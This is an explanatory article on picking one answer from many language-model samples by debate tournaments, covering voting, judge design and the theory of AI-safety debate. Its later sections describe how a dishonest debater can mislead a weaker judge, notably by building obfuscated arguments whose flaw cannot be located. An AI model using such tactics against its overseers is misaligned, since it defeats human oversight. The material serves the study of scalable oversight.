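# Choosing the best of many AI answers by tournament debate

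## Choosing one answer from many

A debate tournament is a way to pick one answer from the many a language model has produced for the same problem. Copies of the model debate the answers two at a time, a judge decides each debate, and the winning answers advance through a bracket until one remains.

*Aspect-wise Pairwise Tournaments for Test-Time Selection* (2026) uses a competition problem as its worked example, which shows why some such procedure is needed. The task is to find the sum of the three values of k for which f(x) = (x − 18)(x − 72)(x − 98)(x − k)/x reaches its minimum at exactly two positive numbers. The values are 8, 32 and 200, so the answer is 240. Suppose a model writes 16 solutions. Four give 240. Seven give 552 because they miss k = 200 and include k = 512, which satisfies the algebra but puts one of the two points at a negative number. The other five give five different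 answers. Every solution is a page of fluent algebra, and there is no answer key to check them against.

The 16 solutions are the candidates. Sampling N candidates and keeping the one that a selection procedure prefers is usually called best-of-N. Coverage is the probability that at least one of the N is correct, and no selection procedure can pick a correct answer more often than that. If each sample is independently correct with probability s, coverage is 1 − (1 − s)^N, which is about 99% for s = 1/4 and N = 16. Average coverage over a whole set of problems grows more slowly with N, because problems differ in difficulty. A model that solves half of the problems half the time and never solves the others also has an average success rate of 1/4, but its coverage can never exceed 50%.

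High coverage helps little if the system can't tell which candidate is right. *When More Sampling Hurts* (Bay and Yearick, 2026) used public logs of repeated sampling to measure the gap between coverage and the accuracy of the most common answer. Given up to 10,000 attempts at each of a set of grade-school word problems, Llama-3-8B-Instruct solved nearly all of them at least once, but its most common answer was right on only 87%. On harder mathematics, a model with one billion parameters reached 88% coverage with 256 attempts, and its most common answer was right on 45%.

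Those models are old and small, and with a better selector, the main limit can instead be whether any of the answers is correct. In *Inference-Time Amplification of Weak Reasoning Models*, Sunkaraneni, Beneventano and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.4 nano write eight patches for each of the 500 software repairs in the benchmark SWE-bench Verified. A single attempt solved 67.0% of the tasks, at least one of the eight patches was correct on 79.0%, and a selector built from critics and head-to-head comparisons reached 76.4%. Better judging of the same patches could therefore have added at most 2.6 points. Of the tasks the system still failed, 89% had no correct patch in the pool, and doubling the pool to 16 raised the share of tasks with a correct patch only to 79.2%. Whether selection is the limit thus depends on the task, the model and the selector already in use.

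### Votes, scores and checkers

The simplest selector is majority voting, also known as self-consistency, which returns the most common final answer among the samples. On the problem above it returns 552. Drawing more samples doesn't help, because the vote converges on the model's most likely answer. Accuracy over many problems therefore levels off at the share of problems on which the most likely answer is correct, a limit that Bay and Yearick call the modal ceiling. On the remaining problems, extra samples reduce the chance of choosing the right answer, because it may win a small vote by luck but will almost never win a large one.

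Voting can succeed even when most attempts are wrong, because the correct answer needs only more votes than any rival. In the log of the one-billion-parameter model, more than half the attempts were correct on just 20% of problems, but the vote was right on 45% because the wrong attempts were split among different answers. Voting does badly where correct answers are rare. *ScaleDiag* (2026) reports such a case in a task where a model must name the point on a screen to click. When the model's default answer was wrong but at least one of eight samples was correct, the correct point often appeared only once or twice.

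Voting also needs short answers that software can match. Two correct proofs or computer programs rarely agree word for word. The system in *Scaling Test-Time Compute to Achieve IOI Gold Medal with Open-Weight Models* (2025), built for the International Olympiad in Informatics, groups programs that behave alike. It then has a model compare representatives of the groups in pairs and ranks the groups by wins.

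Pointwise scoring avoids the matching problem by having a judge model, or a reward model trained to predict quality, grade each candidate alone. The grades tend to be coarse. On a set of word problems, Sunkaraneni and colleagues found that the rate of ties for the top score rose from 56% to 93% as the pool grew from two candidates to eight, while pairwise comparison did not lose its ability to distinguish candidates. A grader can also make the same mistake as the candidate. For example, a grader that overlooks the sign of the second point will give full marks to the wrong answer, 552.

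With a sound checker, such as a proof assistant or a test suite that no wrong program can pass, a system can pick a correct answer whenever it has generated one, so its accuracy can match its coverage. But few tasks have such a checker. Real test suites are finite, so some wrong programs pass them, and there is no test to run on a legal argument or a research proposal.

A selector always needs some information about correctness that the pool does not contain. Sunkaraneni and colleagues prove a version of this by constructing tasks in which almost every candidate is good, yet no amount of sampling helps a selector spot the bad ones. In an experiment, they also kept a pool of patches from Qwen3.6-27B fixed and gave the model comparing them access to the code repository. That model's edge over chance on pairs of one correct and one incorrect patch rose from 4 to 9 percentage points, and the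 share of the available gain that selection recovered rose from 24% to 40%. Debate assumes that arguments can give a judge this kind of information, but they are a less reliable source than a repository because they can mislead.

### The tournament in outline

The model samples N candidates, and the system pairs them off. In each match, other instances of the model act as debaters, arguing for and against the two candidates. A judge, which may be a person or another model and is often weaker than the debaters, reads the debate and picks a winner. Winners advance and losers drop out until one candidate is left, which the system returns. With 16 candidates, this takes four rounds and 15 matches. When 240 meets 552, the debater for 240 can point to k = 512, so the judge only has to check one sign instead of two pages of algebra.

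Many systems run the tournament without debate. In *Aspect-wise Pairwise Tournaments for Test-Time Selection*, eight candidates enter a single-elimination bracket of seven matches. A panel of verifier models compares each pair, and the majority decides which one advances. A strong candidate can be eliminated early by a difficult opponent, though the paper reports that this was rarely a problem. In both this system and the one for the informatics olympiad, the judge sees the two candidates but no arguments, so the results are evidence about tournaments but don't show what debaters would add.

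"Copies of a model" here means separate runs of the same weights. Each run has its own context, the text it receives as input, which includes nothing from another run's context unless the system passes it on. Copies differ because sampling is random and because they get different instructions, such as to write a solution, defend one, or judge between two. In *OpenDeepThink* (2026), for example, a single model both writes the candidates and judges the comparisons between them. This is convenient, but copies share blind spots, so a model that tends to let k = 512 through when solving may well let it through when judging.

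### Debate as discussion

Most papers with "multi-agent debate" in the title study a method that Yilun Du and colleagues introduced in 2023, not tournament debate. As *Multi-LLM Debate* (Estornell and Liu, 2024) describes Du's method, every agent first answers the question alone. In each later round, every agent sees all the answers from the previous round and keeps or changes its own. The process stops when the agents agree or the rounds run out, and a majority vote settles any remaining disagreement. Du's team reported gains over a single model on arithmetic, factual questions and short biographies.

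Quanta Magazine's *Debate May Help AI Models Converge on Truth* contrasts copies that converge on an answer in this way with copies that try to convince a judge, the form of debate that Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed in 2018. Some methods called multi-agent debate do end with a judge, but in the standard form the agents don't have to defend a side, and no one outside the discussion judges it. The agents can also write new answers during the discussion, whereas a plain tournament only chooses among the candidates it started with.

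Three agents debating for three rounds generate nine answers, so a fairer test than beating a single model is beating a vote over nine independent samples. *Beyond Symmetric Agents* (Ferreira, Liu and Zheng, 2026) makes that comparison with 23 open models. Averaged over four tasks, one agent alone scored 80.4%, debate 84.4% and the nine-sample vote 84.8%. The vote was significantly better on commonsense questions, and the other three tasks were ties. Debate also used 3.4 times as many tokens, because agents must reread one another at every round, and nearly all of its benefit came from the first exchange. Long transcripts had been overflowing the models' context windows unnoticed, and fixing this moved debate from 1.8 points behind to level. Older comparisons that didn't check for this fault may have been unfair to debate.

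An earlier and broader survey, *If Multi-Agent Debate is the Answer, What is the Question?* (Zhang, Cui and colleagues, 2025), points the same way. It tested five debate methods with four models on nine benchmarks, using about six model calls each. None of the methods beat a single chain of reasoning in more than 20% of the 36 combinations of model and benchmark, and they fell further behind voting with a similar number of calls. The one encouraging result was that debates improved when the agents were different models. Ferreira and colleagues later compared mixed-team debates with a vote over samples from the same mix of models, and the debates scored about one point lower. Much of the benefit of mixing seems to come from having the better models on the team, which a vote can also use.

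The most lopsided result comes from *Think More or Read More?* (Nguyen, Gupta and Le, 2026), which compared debate with voting in 980 settings where reading and reasoning draw on one fixed allowance of tokens. Voting matched or beat debate in 93% of them. Voting was significantly ahead in 57% and debate in 0.5%, with no significant difference in the rest. Debate suffers because every token an agent uses to read its peers is one it can't use to think. With one 7-billion-parameter model on word problems, voting led by 42 points at an allowance of 1,200 tokens and by less than one point at 6,000. The 93% is therefore partly due to small allowances, though even with large ones debate only drew level.

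*Debate or Vote* (Choi, Zhu and Li, 2025) offers a simple model of why discussion would add so little. It treats an agent's belief as an urn of balls, for example ten balls with four marked with the right answer. The agent then gives the right answer with probability 0.4, and so do its peers, which are copies of it. Hearing five answers adds five balls, of which two on average are right, so the urn now holds on average six right balls out of 15, which is again 0.4. The belief may change in any one debate, but its expected value stays the same (it is a martingale), so the only systematic gain comes from the vote. The paper's experiments fit the model. A vote over the first answers of five Qwen2.5-7B agents averaged 76.9% across seven benchmarks, against 73.8% for the best debate variant, and used less compute than the debates.

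The argument's weak point is that the urn counts answers and ignores the reasons for them. If good arguments move agents more than bad ones do, belief drifts toward the truth and the result no longer holds. *Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate* (2026) presents this result alongside a rival theorem, in which a hidden concept governs the agents' responses and debate can beat the vote. The two results start from different assumptions, so the dispute is about how models behave when they read each other's responses. In *The Cost of Consensus*, Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026) found that small models, with 7 to 8 billion parameters, uncritically adopted the majority's answer in up to 85.5% of cases in the worst configuration. Estornell and Liu prove that accuracy falls as more agents share a misconception, which is likely when the agents are copies of one model.

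There are exceptions. *MADIAVE* (2025) reports 87.9% for debate against 86.7% for a vote, at ten calls each, on the narrow task of inferring product attributes that a listing doesn't state. In *When Debate Helps* (2026), teams of agents picked for the variety of their answers did better on average than ordinary debate or a vote. *L-MAD* (2026) finds that on legal questions, consensus works better for models of 30 billion parameters and up, while voting works better for models of 8 billion. That result concerns the decision rule more than the compute, but it is a reason not to assume that the other findings will hold for today's best models, since nearly all of them come from far smaller ones.

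Unlike a tournament, discussion can produce an answer that isn't already in the pool. *Statistical Scouting Finds Debate-Safe but Not Debate-Useful Cases* (Hu, Shen and Lakshmipathi, 2026) gave debate and a three-sample vote the same limit on generated tokens. On questions that require several steps of lookup, debate beat the vote in one of two models, 43.7% to 40.3%, but the same model's debates lost on word problems, 60.7% to 83.3%. In 66% of the cases where debate was right and the vote was wrong, all three samples had agreed on a wrong answer. A tournament over those samples could not have found the right answer, because none of them contained it.

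A debate tournament is strongest in the opposite case, where the right answer is present but outnumbered. Seven of the 16 solutions to the problem about k give 552, and a discussion that follows the most common answer will probably settle on it, as the vote does. A bracket can return 240 even if only one candidate has it, provided that candidate keeps winning. None of the comparisons between debate and voting above tested such a bracket. The closest is one of the five methods that Zhang and colleagues tested, in which an affirmative and a negative agent present their answers to a judge. It did not significantly improve on a single chain of reasoning, but it uses one debate rather than a knockout among sampled candidates. The comparisons do establish that a debate tournament has to beat both a vote and a tournament of plain comparisons at the same compute.

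Whether a tournament can pick a correct answer depends on its match accuracy, p, and on how it handles wrong verdicts. Match accuracy is how often the correct candidate wins a contested match, meaning one in which exactly one of the two candidates is correct. The debaters' only job is to raise p. In a 16-candidate knockout, a lone correct solution must win four matches in a row, so a single wrong verdict eliminates it.

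## How two candidates are debated

In the most common match design, two instances of a model each defend one candidate before the judge. Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) ran such matches in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, using questions about science-fiction stories with two short answers as the candidates.

Khan and colleagues gave their two debaters nearly identical prompts, which contained the rules, the answer to defend and the transcript so far. Each debater also had a private scratchpad for reasoning. Both wrote a first argument without seeing the other's. The system added the two arguments to the transcript, and the debaters then took a second and third turn in the same way. Khan and colleagues chose three turns so that a debater could attack the opponent's case in the second and answer the attack on its own case in the third. The judge then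 read the question, the answers and the transcript, but not the story the question was about, and chose an answer. In a tournament, the judge normally has the problem and both solutions in full, so it can check an argument against them.

The judge can give its verdict as a choice, a pair of scores or a probability. A probability is more useful than a choice because it distinguishes a narrow win from a clear one. The judge can state the probability, as the rules in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023) require, or the system can read it from the probabilities that the judge model assigns to the letters A and B.

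In a contested match someone has to defend the wrong candidate, and many models do this badly. *NYU Code Debates Update/Postmortem* reports that the experiment was dropped mainly because GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Opus couldn't argue competently for wrong answers to easy coding questions. Khan and colleagues also found that debaters with the wrong answer often conceded. This spoils an experiment on whether a judge can resist a skilled liar, but a tournament loses nothing when a debater gives up on a wrong candidate. The risk for a tournament is that a debater gives up on the correct candidate, as might happen when a copy that would itself have answered 552 has to defend the correct answer, 240.

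### Teams, critics and simulated panels

Harrasse, Bandi and Bandi (2024), in *Debate, Deliberate, Decide (D3)*, describe two protocols that end with a jury. In the team protocol, three advocates per candidate, all separate copies of one model, each write a defence, and another model call merges each team's defences into one. A judge scores the merged defences on six criteria. Five model instances with personas, such as a retired ethics professor or a technology entrepreneur, then read everything and vote as jurors. Neither team replies to the other, so the result is closer to two written submissions than to a debate.

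In D3's other protocol, Single Advocate Multi-Round Evaluation (SAMRE), copies of a model debate each other directly, with one advocate per candidate. Each advocate sees the opponent's last argument and the judge's feedback before writing again. The debate stops when the gap between the judge's scores stabilizes or a token budget runs out, and the jury then votes as before.

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) examines one candidate at a time. The proposer, which wrote the solution, argues for it. A critic, another instance of the same model, commits to agreeing or disagreeing with the solution. Each then makes two speeches, and the judge rules the solution right or wrong. Neither copy has to defend a position it would reject, but when the critic agrees, both argue the same side. To decide a match this way, a system has to run the procedure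 once for each candidate. If only one solution passes, it wins, but if both pass or both fail, the system needs another way to choose.

In the design that uses the least compute, one instance responds to a single prompt by writing a panel discussion between several experts that ends with a verdict. Google's Co-Scientist ranks research hypotheses with a prompt of this kind. The same run writes every expert's arguments and the verdict in one context, so no side has private reasoning or an independent reading of the problem. This makes the method a plain comparison in which the judge writes its reasoning as a dialogue.

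### Settings that can change the verdict

**Turn order.** When debaters speak in sequence, the second speaker sees the first speaker's latest argument and gets the last word. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) uses simultaneous turns because an earlier study found that sequential turns can bias the judge toward the second speaker. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) compared the two arrangements and found no significant difference in accuracy. Simultaneous turns look like the safer default, since they treat both sides alike and can run in parallel, but neither debater can answer a false claim made in the final turn. *Multi-Agent Debate Strategies* (2026), a survey, also describes hybrids that alternate simultaneous and sequential phases but are more complicated to orchestrate.

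**Number of turns.** More turns rarely help. Kenton and colleagues found no significant effect when they cut debates from three turns to one. In the experiments by Elasky and colleagues where the critic helped the judge, the judge reached the same verdict in 94–99% of cases when all the speeches were removed and only the critic's opening stance was left. In Khan and colleagues' experiments, model judges were most accurate after one or two turns, and GPT-3.5-Turbo judged significantly worse in longer debates. A short match is therefore a reasonable default, at least when the debaters have not been specially trained to use later turns.

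Model judges tend to prefer the longer argument. Khan and colleagues ran a small tournament among debaters told to write 100, 200 or 300 words, and those with higher limits won more often. They therefore asked for 100 words and discarded any argument under 70 or over 150. Software has to enforce such a limit because models overshoot, sometimes by 70 words. In a tournament, limiting the arguments can't fully remove the bias, since the candidate answers also differ in length. The limit also excludes any objection that needs a long derivation.

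**Quotations.** In the same experiments, debaters could quote the story, and software marked each quotation as verified if the words appeared there. Judges did worse when debaters could only argue and better when debaters could only quote, which suggests that debaters with the wrong answer could mislead judges more easily in their own words. Some judges still believed unverified quotations even when told to ignore them. In a tournament over solutions, software could check quoted lines in the same way, or run a test input that a debater claims will break a program. The judge still has to decide whether a verified quotation supports the claim.

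**Order of the candidates.** A judge with position bias can change its verdict when the same two candidates trade places. Khan and colleagues therefore judged every debate twice, swapping the debaters' order the second time. Suppose the judge gives the correct candidate a probability of 0.80 when it comes first and 0.40 when it comes second. The candidate would lose if it were judged only in second place, but it wins on the average, 0.60. If the system records only the judge's choices, the two judgments tie. Averaging doesn't help if the judge is overconfident in both orders, because 0.98 and 0.02 average to 0.50. GPT-4-Turbo was sometimes more than 98% confident even when a swap reversed its decision.

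Kenton and colleagues found no significant gain in mean accuracy from running both orders and suggest that randomising the order is enough. They seem to have scored the two orders separately and averaged the results, which on average gives the same accuracy as a random order. That is a sensible way to measure a judge, but it doesn't test whether combining the two probabilities gives a better verdict in a single match, which can eliminate a candidate.

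Random error has a separate remedy, which is to have the judge decide the same debate several times and take the majority vote. Khan and colleagues gained about 4 percentage points of accuracy this way, and three votes were enough.

**Ties and "both wrong".** Forcing the judge to pick a winner loses nothing in a contested match. But many matches pair two wrong candidates, and if the judge could reject both, the system could draw new samples. The prompt has to offer that option. *Arbiters of Ambivalence* (Radharapu, Revel and colleagues, 2025) studied questions on which people disagree and found that models rarely took a neutral position unless the prompt listed one. Even when the option is offered, the judge may not use it. In a LessWrong post from February 2026, Elasky and Nakasako let the judge pass or fail each of two solutions separately, and on coding problems GPT-5-nano seldom failed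 both after reading a debate between two wrong ones. A bracket also needs one winner per match, so a system that allows ties needs a rule for breaking them.

### How well D3 works

Harrasse and colleagues tested D3 on three benchmarks that record which of two answers people prefer, with GPT-4-Turbo playing every role. On MT-Bench, a set of conversational questions, a single judge agreed with the human preference 72.5% of the time. The team protocol reached 85.1% and SAMRE 86.3%, while ChatEval, an earlier system in which the evaluators discuss the answers among themselves, reached 78.2%. On the other two benchmarks, AlignBench and AUTO-J, D3 beat the single judge by about 14 or 15 points. With the open model Llama-3-70B as the evaluator, the team protocol beat the single judge on MT-Bench by only 5.6 points and ChatEval by less than one. These figures measure agreement with people's preferences,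 which are often about style or helpfulness, so they don't estimate match accuracy on problems with one correct answer.

It is also unclear how much of the gain comes from arguing. Harrasse and colleagues report that one juror without a persona scored 72.5%, five such jurors 81.3%, and five with personas 85.1%, so most of the improvement came from having more votes. On coding, mathematics and factual questions, personas added only half a point. The one juror scored exactly the same as the plain single judge, so either the advocates' defences added nothing or that juror didn't read them, in which case the comparison can't show their effect. There is no test of five jurors who see the two answers without the defences, which would help separate the effect of arguing from that of extra votes.

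The paper also includes a proof that having several advocates per side widens the expected gap between the judge's scores for the better and the worse answer. The proof keeps only each side's best-scoring defence and assumes that the better answer gains more from this. That assumption can fail if defences of the worse answer vary more in quality. Suppose every defence of the better answer scores 10, and a defence of the worse answer scores 0 or 9 with equal probability. With one advocate each, the average gap is 10 − 4.5 = 5.5. With three, the worse answer's best defence scores 9 in seven cases out of eight, or 7.875 on average, and the gap shrinks to 2.125.

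Another objection is that D3 beat a badly prompted judge. *A test of the Single Advocate Multi-Round Evaluation (SAMRE) method*, a blog post from January 2025, raises it against *Adversarial Multi-Agent Evaluation of Large Language Models through Iterative Debates*. That paper is almost certainly an earlier version of the D3 paper, since the method has the same name and the prompt for the single judge is essentially the same. The prompt describes the single judge's task as scoring a debate, includes a criterion for how well each answer addressed its opponent's points even though there was no exchange, and leaves the model to add up its own scores. The blogger rewrote it so that the judge analyses each criterion before scoring it and software does the arithmetic. On 500 MT-Bench conversations with GPT-4o mini, agreement with people was 0.364 for the judge with the rewritten prompt and 0.215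 for SAMRE, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

Those two numbers are weak evidence against debate. In the code printed in the post, both advocates argue for candidate A, the scoring prompt leaves out their arguments, and there is no jury. The code also uses the same scoring prompt for both methods, with the model's randomness set to zero, so it doesn't explain why the results differ so much. The criticism of the original prompt is still sound. Harrasse and colleagues list that prompt in the later version too, so some of D3's lead may come from a weak baseline.

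### One match in full

In this invented match, the problem is to count the whole numbers from 1 to 100 that are divisible by 4 or by 6. Both candidates add the 25 multiples of 4 to the 16 multiples of 6, then subtract to correct for double counting. Candidate A subtracts the eight multiples of 12 and gets 33, which is correct. Candidate B subtracts the four multiples of 24 and gets 37. Each debater has two turns of at most 60 words, and they write simultaneously.

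In its first turn, the debater for A points out that 12 is divisible by both 4 and 6 but not by 24, so candidate B has counted it twice. The debater for B, which can't see A's turn yet, argues that any number divisible by both 4 and 6 must be divisible by their product, and that candidate A has therefore subtracted too much.

Each debater now reads the other's argument. The debater for A lists all four numbers that candidate B counts twice (12, 36, 60 and 84). She explains that multiplying the divisors works only when they share no factor, as with 4 and 5. The debater for B replies that the product rule is standard and that one awkward number doesn't overturn it.

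The judge begins with the number 12, because the two sides make incompatible claims about it. It divides 12 by 4 and by 6, gets no remainder, and sees that 12 is not a multiple of 24. This counterexample is enough to show that the product rule is false here. The judge then counts eight multiples of 12 up to 100, computes 25 + 16 − 8 = 33, and gives candidate A a probability of 0.97. A second judge call with the candidates' order swapped gives 0.93. The system records a win for A at 0.95.

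The match took six model calls, four by debaters and two by the judge, on top of the two that wrote the candidates. The example favours debate because the mistake can be refuted in one sentence, which the judge can check with two divisions. A good judge would probably have found the mistake without help.

The same count for the other designs, again leaving out the calls that wrote the candidates, looks like this:

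| Design | Do separate copies debate? | Calls for one match |
|---|---|---|
| Plain comparison, both orders | No | 2 |
| Simulated panel, one order | No | 1 |
| Two debaters, two turns each, both orders | Yes | 4 + 2 = 6 |
| Khan and colleagues, three turns each, both orders | Yes | 6 + 2 = 8 |
| D3, three advocates per candidate | Separate copies, but no replies | 6 + 2 + 1 + 5 = 14 |
| D3, one advocate per candidate, two turns each | Yes | 6 + 5 = 11 |
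| Proposer and critic, run for each candidate | Only if the critic disagrees | 2 × 6 = 12 |
| Critic's opening stance only, run for each candidate | No exchange | 2 × 2 = 4 |

Some systems use many more calls than this. In the strongest setting Khan and colleagues tried, each argument was the best of 16 drafts, so each debate needed 96 drafts before judging. Calls also differ in length, because a juror or judge must read the whole transcript. Harrasse and colleagues report an average of 3,050 tokens for a match with teams and 850 for a single judge. Their count probably leaves out some of the reading, because five jurors who each read both answers should need more than 4,000 tokens between them.

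A knockout with 16 candidates has 15 matches. If two debaters take two turns each and a judge then compares the candidates in both orders, each match takes six model calls, or 90 for the whole tournament. Comparing the candidates in both orders without a debate takes 30.

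## Why the correct side might have the advantage

A judge that can't solve a problem may still pick the right candidate if true claims are easier to defend than false ones. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) bases a training method on this idea. Two agents each state an answer to a question and then take turns making short statements, and a person decides which agent said the most true and useful things. The game is zero-sum, so each agent has a reason to expose the other's mistakes. The central claim is that in this game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". Irving and colleagues add that whether this is true in a given setting is an empirical question.

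The correct side may have the advantage because a wrong solution has at least one false step, and the opposing debater needs to find only one. The debater for the wrong solution has to defend whichever step the opponent picks, often with further false claims that the opponent can also attack. For this to work, the judge has to let one decisive flaw outweigh any number of appealing points. That rule suits a proof or a program, where one error can be fatal, better than a case built from many pieces of weak evidence. For such cases, Irving and colleagues propose that debaters state their confidence in each point, so that an opponent gains nothing by attacking a point the debater has already called weak.

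The experiment in "AI safety via debate" used an image classifier as the judge. The classifier saw only six pixels of a handwritten digit. Two programs that could see the whole image each argued for a digit by choosing three of those pixels. With six random pixels, the classifier named the right digit 59.4% of the time. With debate, the correct digit won on 88.9% of images, even though the liar could use whichever false digit worked best. The figure fell to 74.4% when the liar didn't have to commit to a digit in advance. A tournament also fixes both candidates before the match, which should help the correct side. But the programs couldn't lie about a pixel, and they simulated 10,000 continuations before each move using the judge itself, so they played far better than a prompted language model can.

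### What perfect debaters could prove

Irving and colleagues support their claim with a theorem from complexity theory, which classifies problems by the time or memory needed to solve them. They replace the human judge with a polynomial-time algorithm, meaning one whose running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's length. On its own, this judge can decide only the problems in the class P. If one debater supplies a proof for it to check, it can decide the problems in NP, and each further reply and counter-reply lets it decide more. If the number of turns can also grow polynomially, the judge can decide every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. One example is determining which player can force a win at Go when the number of moves is limited. No one can search all the possible games, but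 two perfect players could settle the question by playing one, and a novice could judge the result by counting the score.

The theorem requires both debaters to play optimally with unlimited computing power and the judge to apply its rule without error. It also allows a different rule for each problem, so it doesn't show that any particular person or model is a good enough judge. Irving and colleagues call the result an analogy and don't expect real systems to solve all of PSPACE.

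### Halving a disagreement

Suppose two candidates start a 1,024-step calculation from the same number but reach different results. Each debater states the value after step 512. If the two values match, the candidates diverge somewhere in steps 513 to 1,024. If the values differ, they diverge in steps 1 to 512. Either way, half of the calculation is no longer in dispute, and the debaters halve the rest in the same way. If the wrong candidate goes astray at step 700 and its debater reports its values faithfully, the debate runs like this:

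| Turn | Debaters compare values after step | Do they match? | Steps still in dispute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 512 | Yes | 513–1,024 |
| 2 | 768 | No | 513–768 |
| 3 | 640 | Yes | 641–768 |
| 4 | 704 | No | 641–704 |
| 5 | 672 | Yes | 673–704 |
| 6 | 688 | Yes | 689–704 |
| 7 | 696 | Yes | 697–704 |
| 8 | 700 | No | 697–700 |
| 9 | 698 | Yes | 699–700 |
| 10 | 699 | Yes | 700 |

The debaters now agree on the value after step 699 and disagree on the value after step 700. The judge carries out that one step and sees who is right.

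The debater for the wrong candidate can change which step the judge checks by lying about intermediate values, but can't avoid defending a false result at that step. If the debater for the correct candidate always states true values, any value both debaters agree on is true. The last disputed step therefore starts from a true value, and the debater for the correct candidate gives its true result.

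The debater for the correct candidate has to be very reliable, though. If it gets each value right 95% of the time, independently, it gets all ten right only 60% of the time, and a skilled opponent can exploit a single mistake. It must also be able to do the calculation. The same procedure would settle a calculation of 2^100 steps in 100 turns, but no real debater could compute the value halfway through. Finally, each step must have a single right result. If the steps involve chance, a liar can choose outcomes that each look plausible but are almost impossible in combination.

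### Obfuscated arguments

*Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) describes a more serious problem, found in tests where people debated physics. A dishonest debater could often build a long argument that both sides knew was wrong, though neither could say where the error was.

Their simplest example uses RSA-2048, a number too large for anyone to factor in practice. Fast tests show that it isn't prime. A dishonest debater claims that it has no prime factors, arguing that it has none below some number X and none above X. At least one of these claims is false, but an opponent who could reliably tell which one at every further split could factor the number. The honest debater therefore doesn't know which half to dispute, so halving fails.

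A debater can set the same trap to defend any false claim F. It picks a statement A that seems to have an even chance of being true, then argues that A is true and that A implies F. Exactly one of those two claims is false, and neither debater knows which. The debater then splits each claim in a similar way. After ten rounds there are 1,024 small claims, one of which is false, and an opponent who guesses has one chance in 1,024 of naming it.

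An honest argument can look just like an obfuscated one to the judge. A long correct proof also depends on every step, and a dishonest opponent can insist that there is a flaw somewhere without naming it. A judge who requires objectors to name the flaw will let obfuscated falsehoods win, but one who accepts general suspicion will reject long correct arguments. Barnes and Christiano concluded that a judge can trust an argument only if it is short enough for the debaters to find a single flaw, or robust enough that only many flaws could overturn it.

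It is less clear how often the problem would arise. Barnes and Christiano doubt that the factoring example would fool a judge in practice, because the honest debater could explain that finding a number's factors is far harder than testing whether it has any. Their physics examples are harder to dismiss, but according to a reply under the post, nobody had systematically tested whether other experts could find the flaws.

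### Writing out every step

One way to prevent obfuscation is to make a debater show all its work. In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023), one debater writes out the whole calculation, the other names a step it claims is false, and the judge checks only that step. For a calculation of T steps, the honest side's work grows in proportion to T log T, and the number of human judgements doesn't grow with T. Even unlimited computing power doesn't help the dishonest side, because a false calculation written out in full contains a false step that the opponent can find by checking each one.

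The judge also has very little to read. In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) show that a judge can settle a debate about the output of a logic circuit with 1,024 gates by reading 13 bits. Ten bits identify the disputed gate, and three give its two inputs and its claimed output. Their general results assume debaters with unlimited computing power, but here the debaters only need to be able to evaluate the circuit.

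Doubly-efficient debate works only for solutions that a careful person could check in full, given enough time. It also needs debaters that can predict how a person would judge each step. When people would disagree about a step, the debater states a probability. In a review of studies on caffeine and learning, for example, a debater might exclude one study and predict that three quarters of raters would find a clear flaw in it. If the opponent objects, the system asks raters and compares their answers with the prediction.

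The guarantee also requires that small errors in these probabilities not add up to a large error in the conclusion. Formally, if no judgement's probability changes by more than δ, the probability of a "yes" at the end may change by at most Kδ. The number of ratings needed grows with K². It doesn't grow with the length of the calculation, but it can still be impractically large: with the constants in the published protocol, it is about 20 million for K = 1. The 2023 paper leaves open what happens when the judge is consistently wrong about some steps.

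### Prover-estimator debate

*Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* points out that a model's own reasoning can be short even when the version a person could check is too long to write out. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) therefore goes back to splitting claims into smaller ones, but no longer asks the opponent to find the flaw.

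The prover splits its claim into a few subclaims, and the estimator estimates the probability that each is true. The prover picks a subclaim and says whether the estimator's probability for it is too high or too low. That subclaim becomes the topic of the next round. The prover scores if the estimator's next probabilities contradict its previous ones in the direction the prover predicted. In the final round, a human judgement takes the place of the estimator's next probabilities.

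Suppose an obfuscated argument has ten subclaims, one of which is false, and neither side knows which. The estimator gives each a 90% chance of being true. Whichever subclaim the prover picks is probably true, so the estimator is off by only 10 percentage points, and by about one point if the prover repeats the trick in the next round. The prover therefore gains almost nothing. The estimator would have lost under the older rules for failing to find the flaw, but now the prover loses unless it can find a serious error in the estimates.

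The cost is that some correct arguments lose as well. The estimator can cast doubt on a 100-step proof by giving every step a 99% chance of being right, because one error somewhere would be enough to sink the proof. The honest prover can show only that each estimate is off by one point. The guarantee for honest provers therefore covers only stable arguments. An argument is ρ-stable if giving each subclaim a chance of at most ε of being wrong gives the conclusion a chance of at most ρε of being wrong. If two thirds of studies support a drug, a quarter of those studies would have to be wrong before the majority changed, so ρ is 4. For a list of 100 steps that must all be right, ρ is 100. (The first preprint defined stability in a way that broke the main theorem, and a version from July 2026 corrects it.)

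The prover must also be able to answer every subclaim it uses. The guarantee against false arguments doesn't need stability, but it applies on average over many questions, not to each one. Training also has to reach an equilibrium in which the estimator has learned the best response to that prover.

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) removes the last two limits. Its challenger can win at once by showing that the argument is too sensitive to its subclaims. Otherwise the challenger picks a subclaim at random, with odds calculated from how the conclusion depends on each one, so it never has to know which is false. If a prover claims that two thirds of papers support a conclusion when most don't, it has misreported at least a quarter of the papers it counts as support, and a random pick from those finds a misreported one with probability at least 1/4. With five levels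 of such claims, the guaranteed chance of catching a lie is (1/4)^5, or 1 in 1,024 for each debate. Catching it with 95% probability could take about 3,000 debates. That is far fewer than the 9.5 billion checks in a full search with 99 papers at each level, but still too many for one match in any tournament. Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol can do much better if it can use human judgement only by asking questions and receiving answers.

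### What this implies for a tournament

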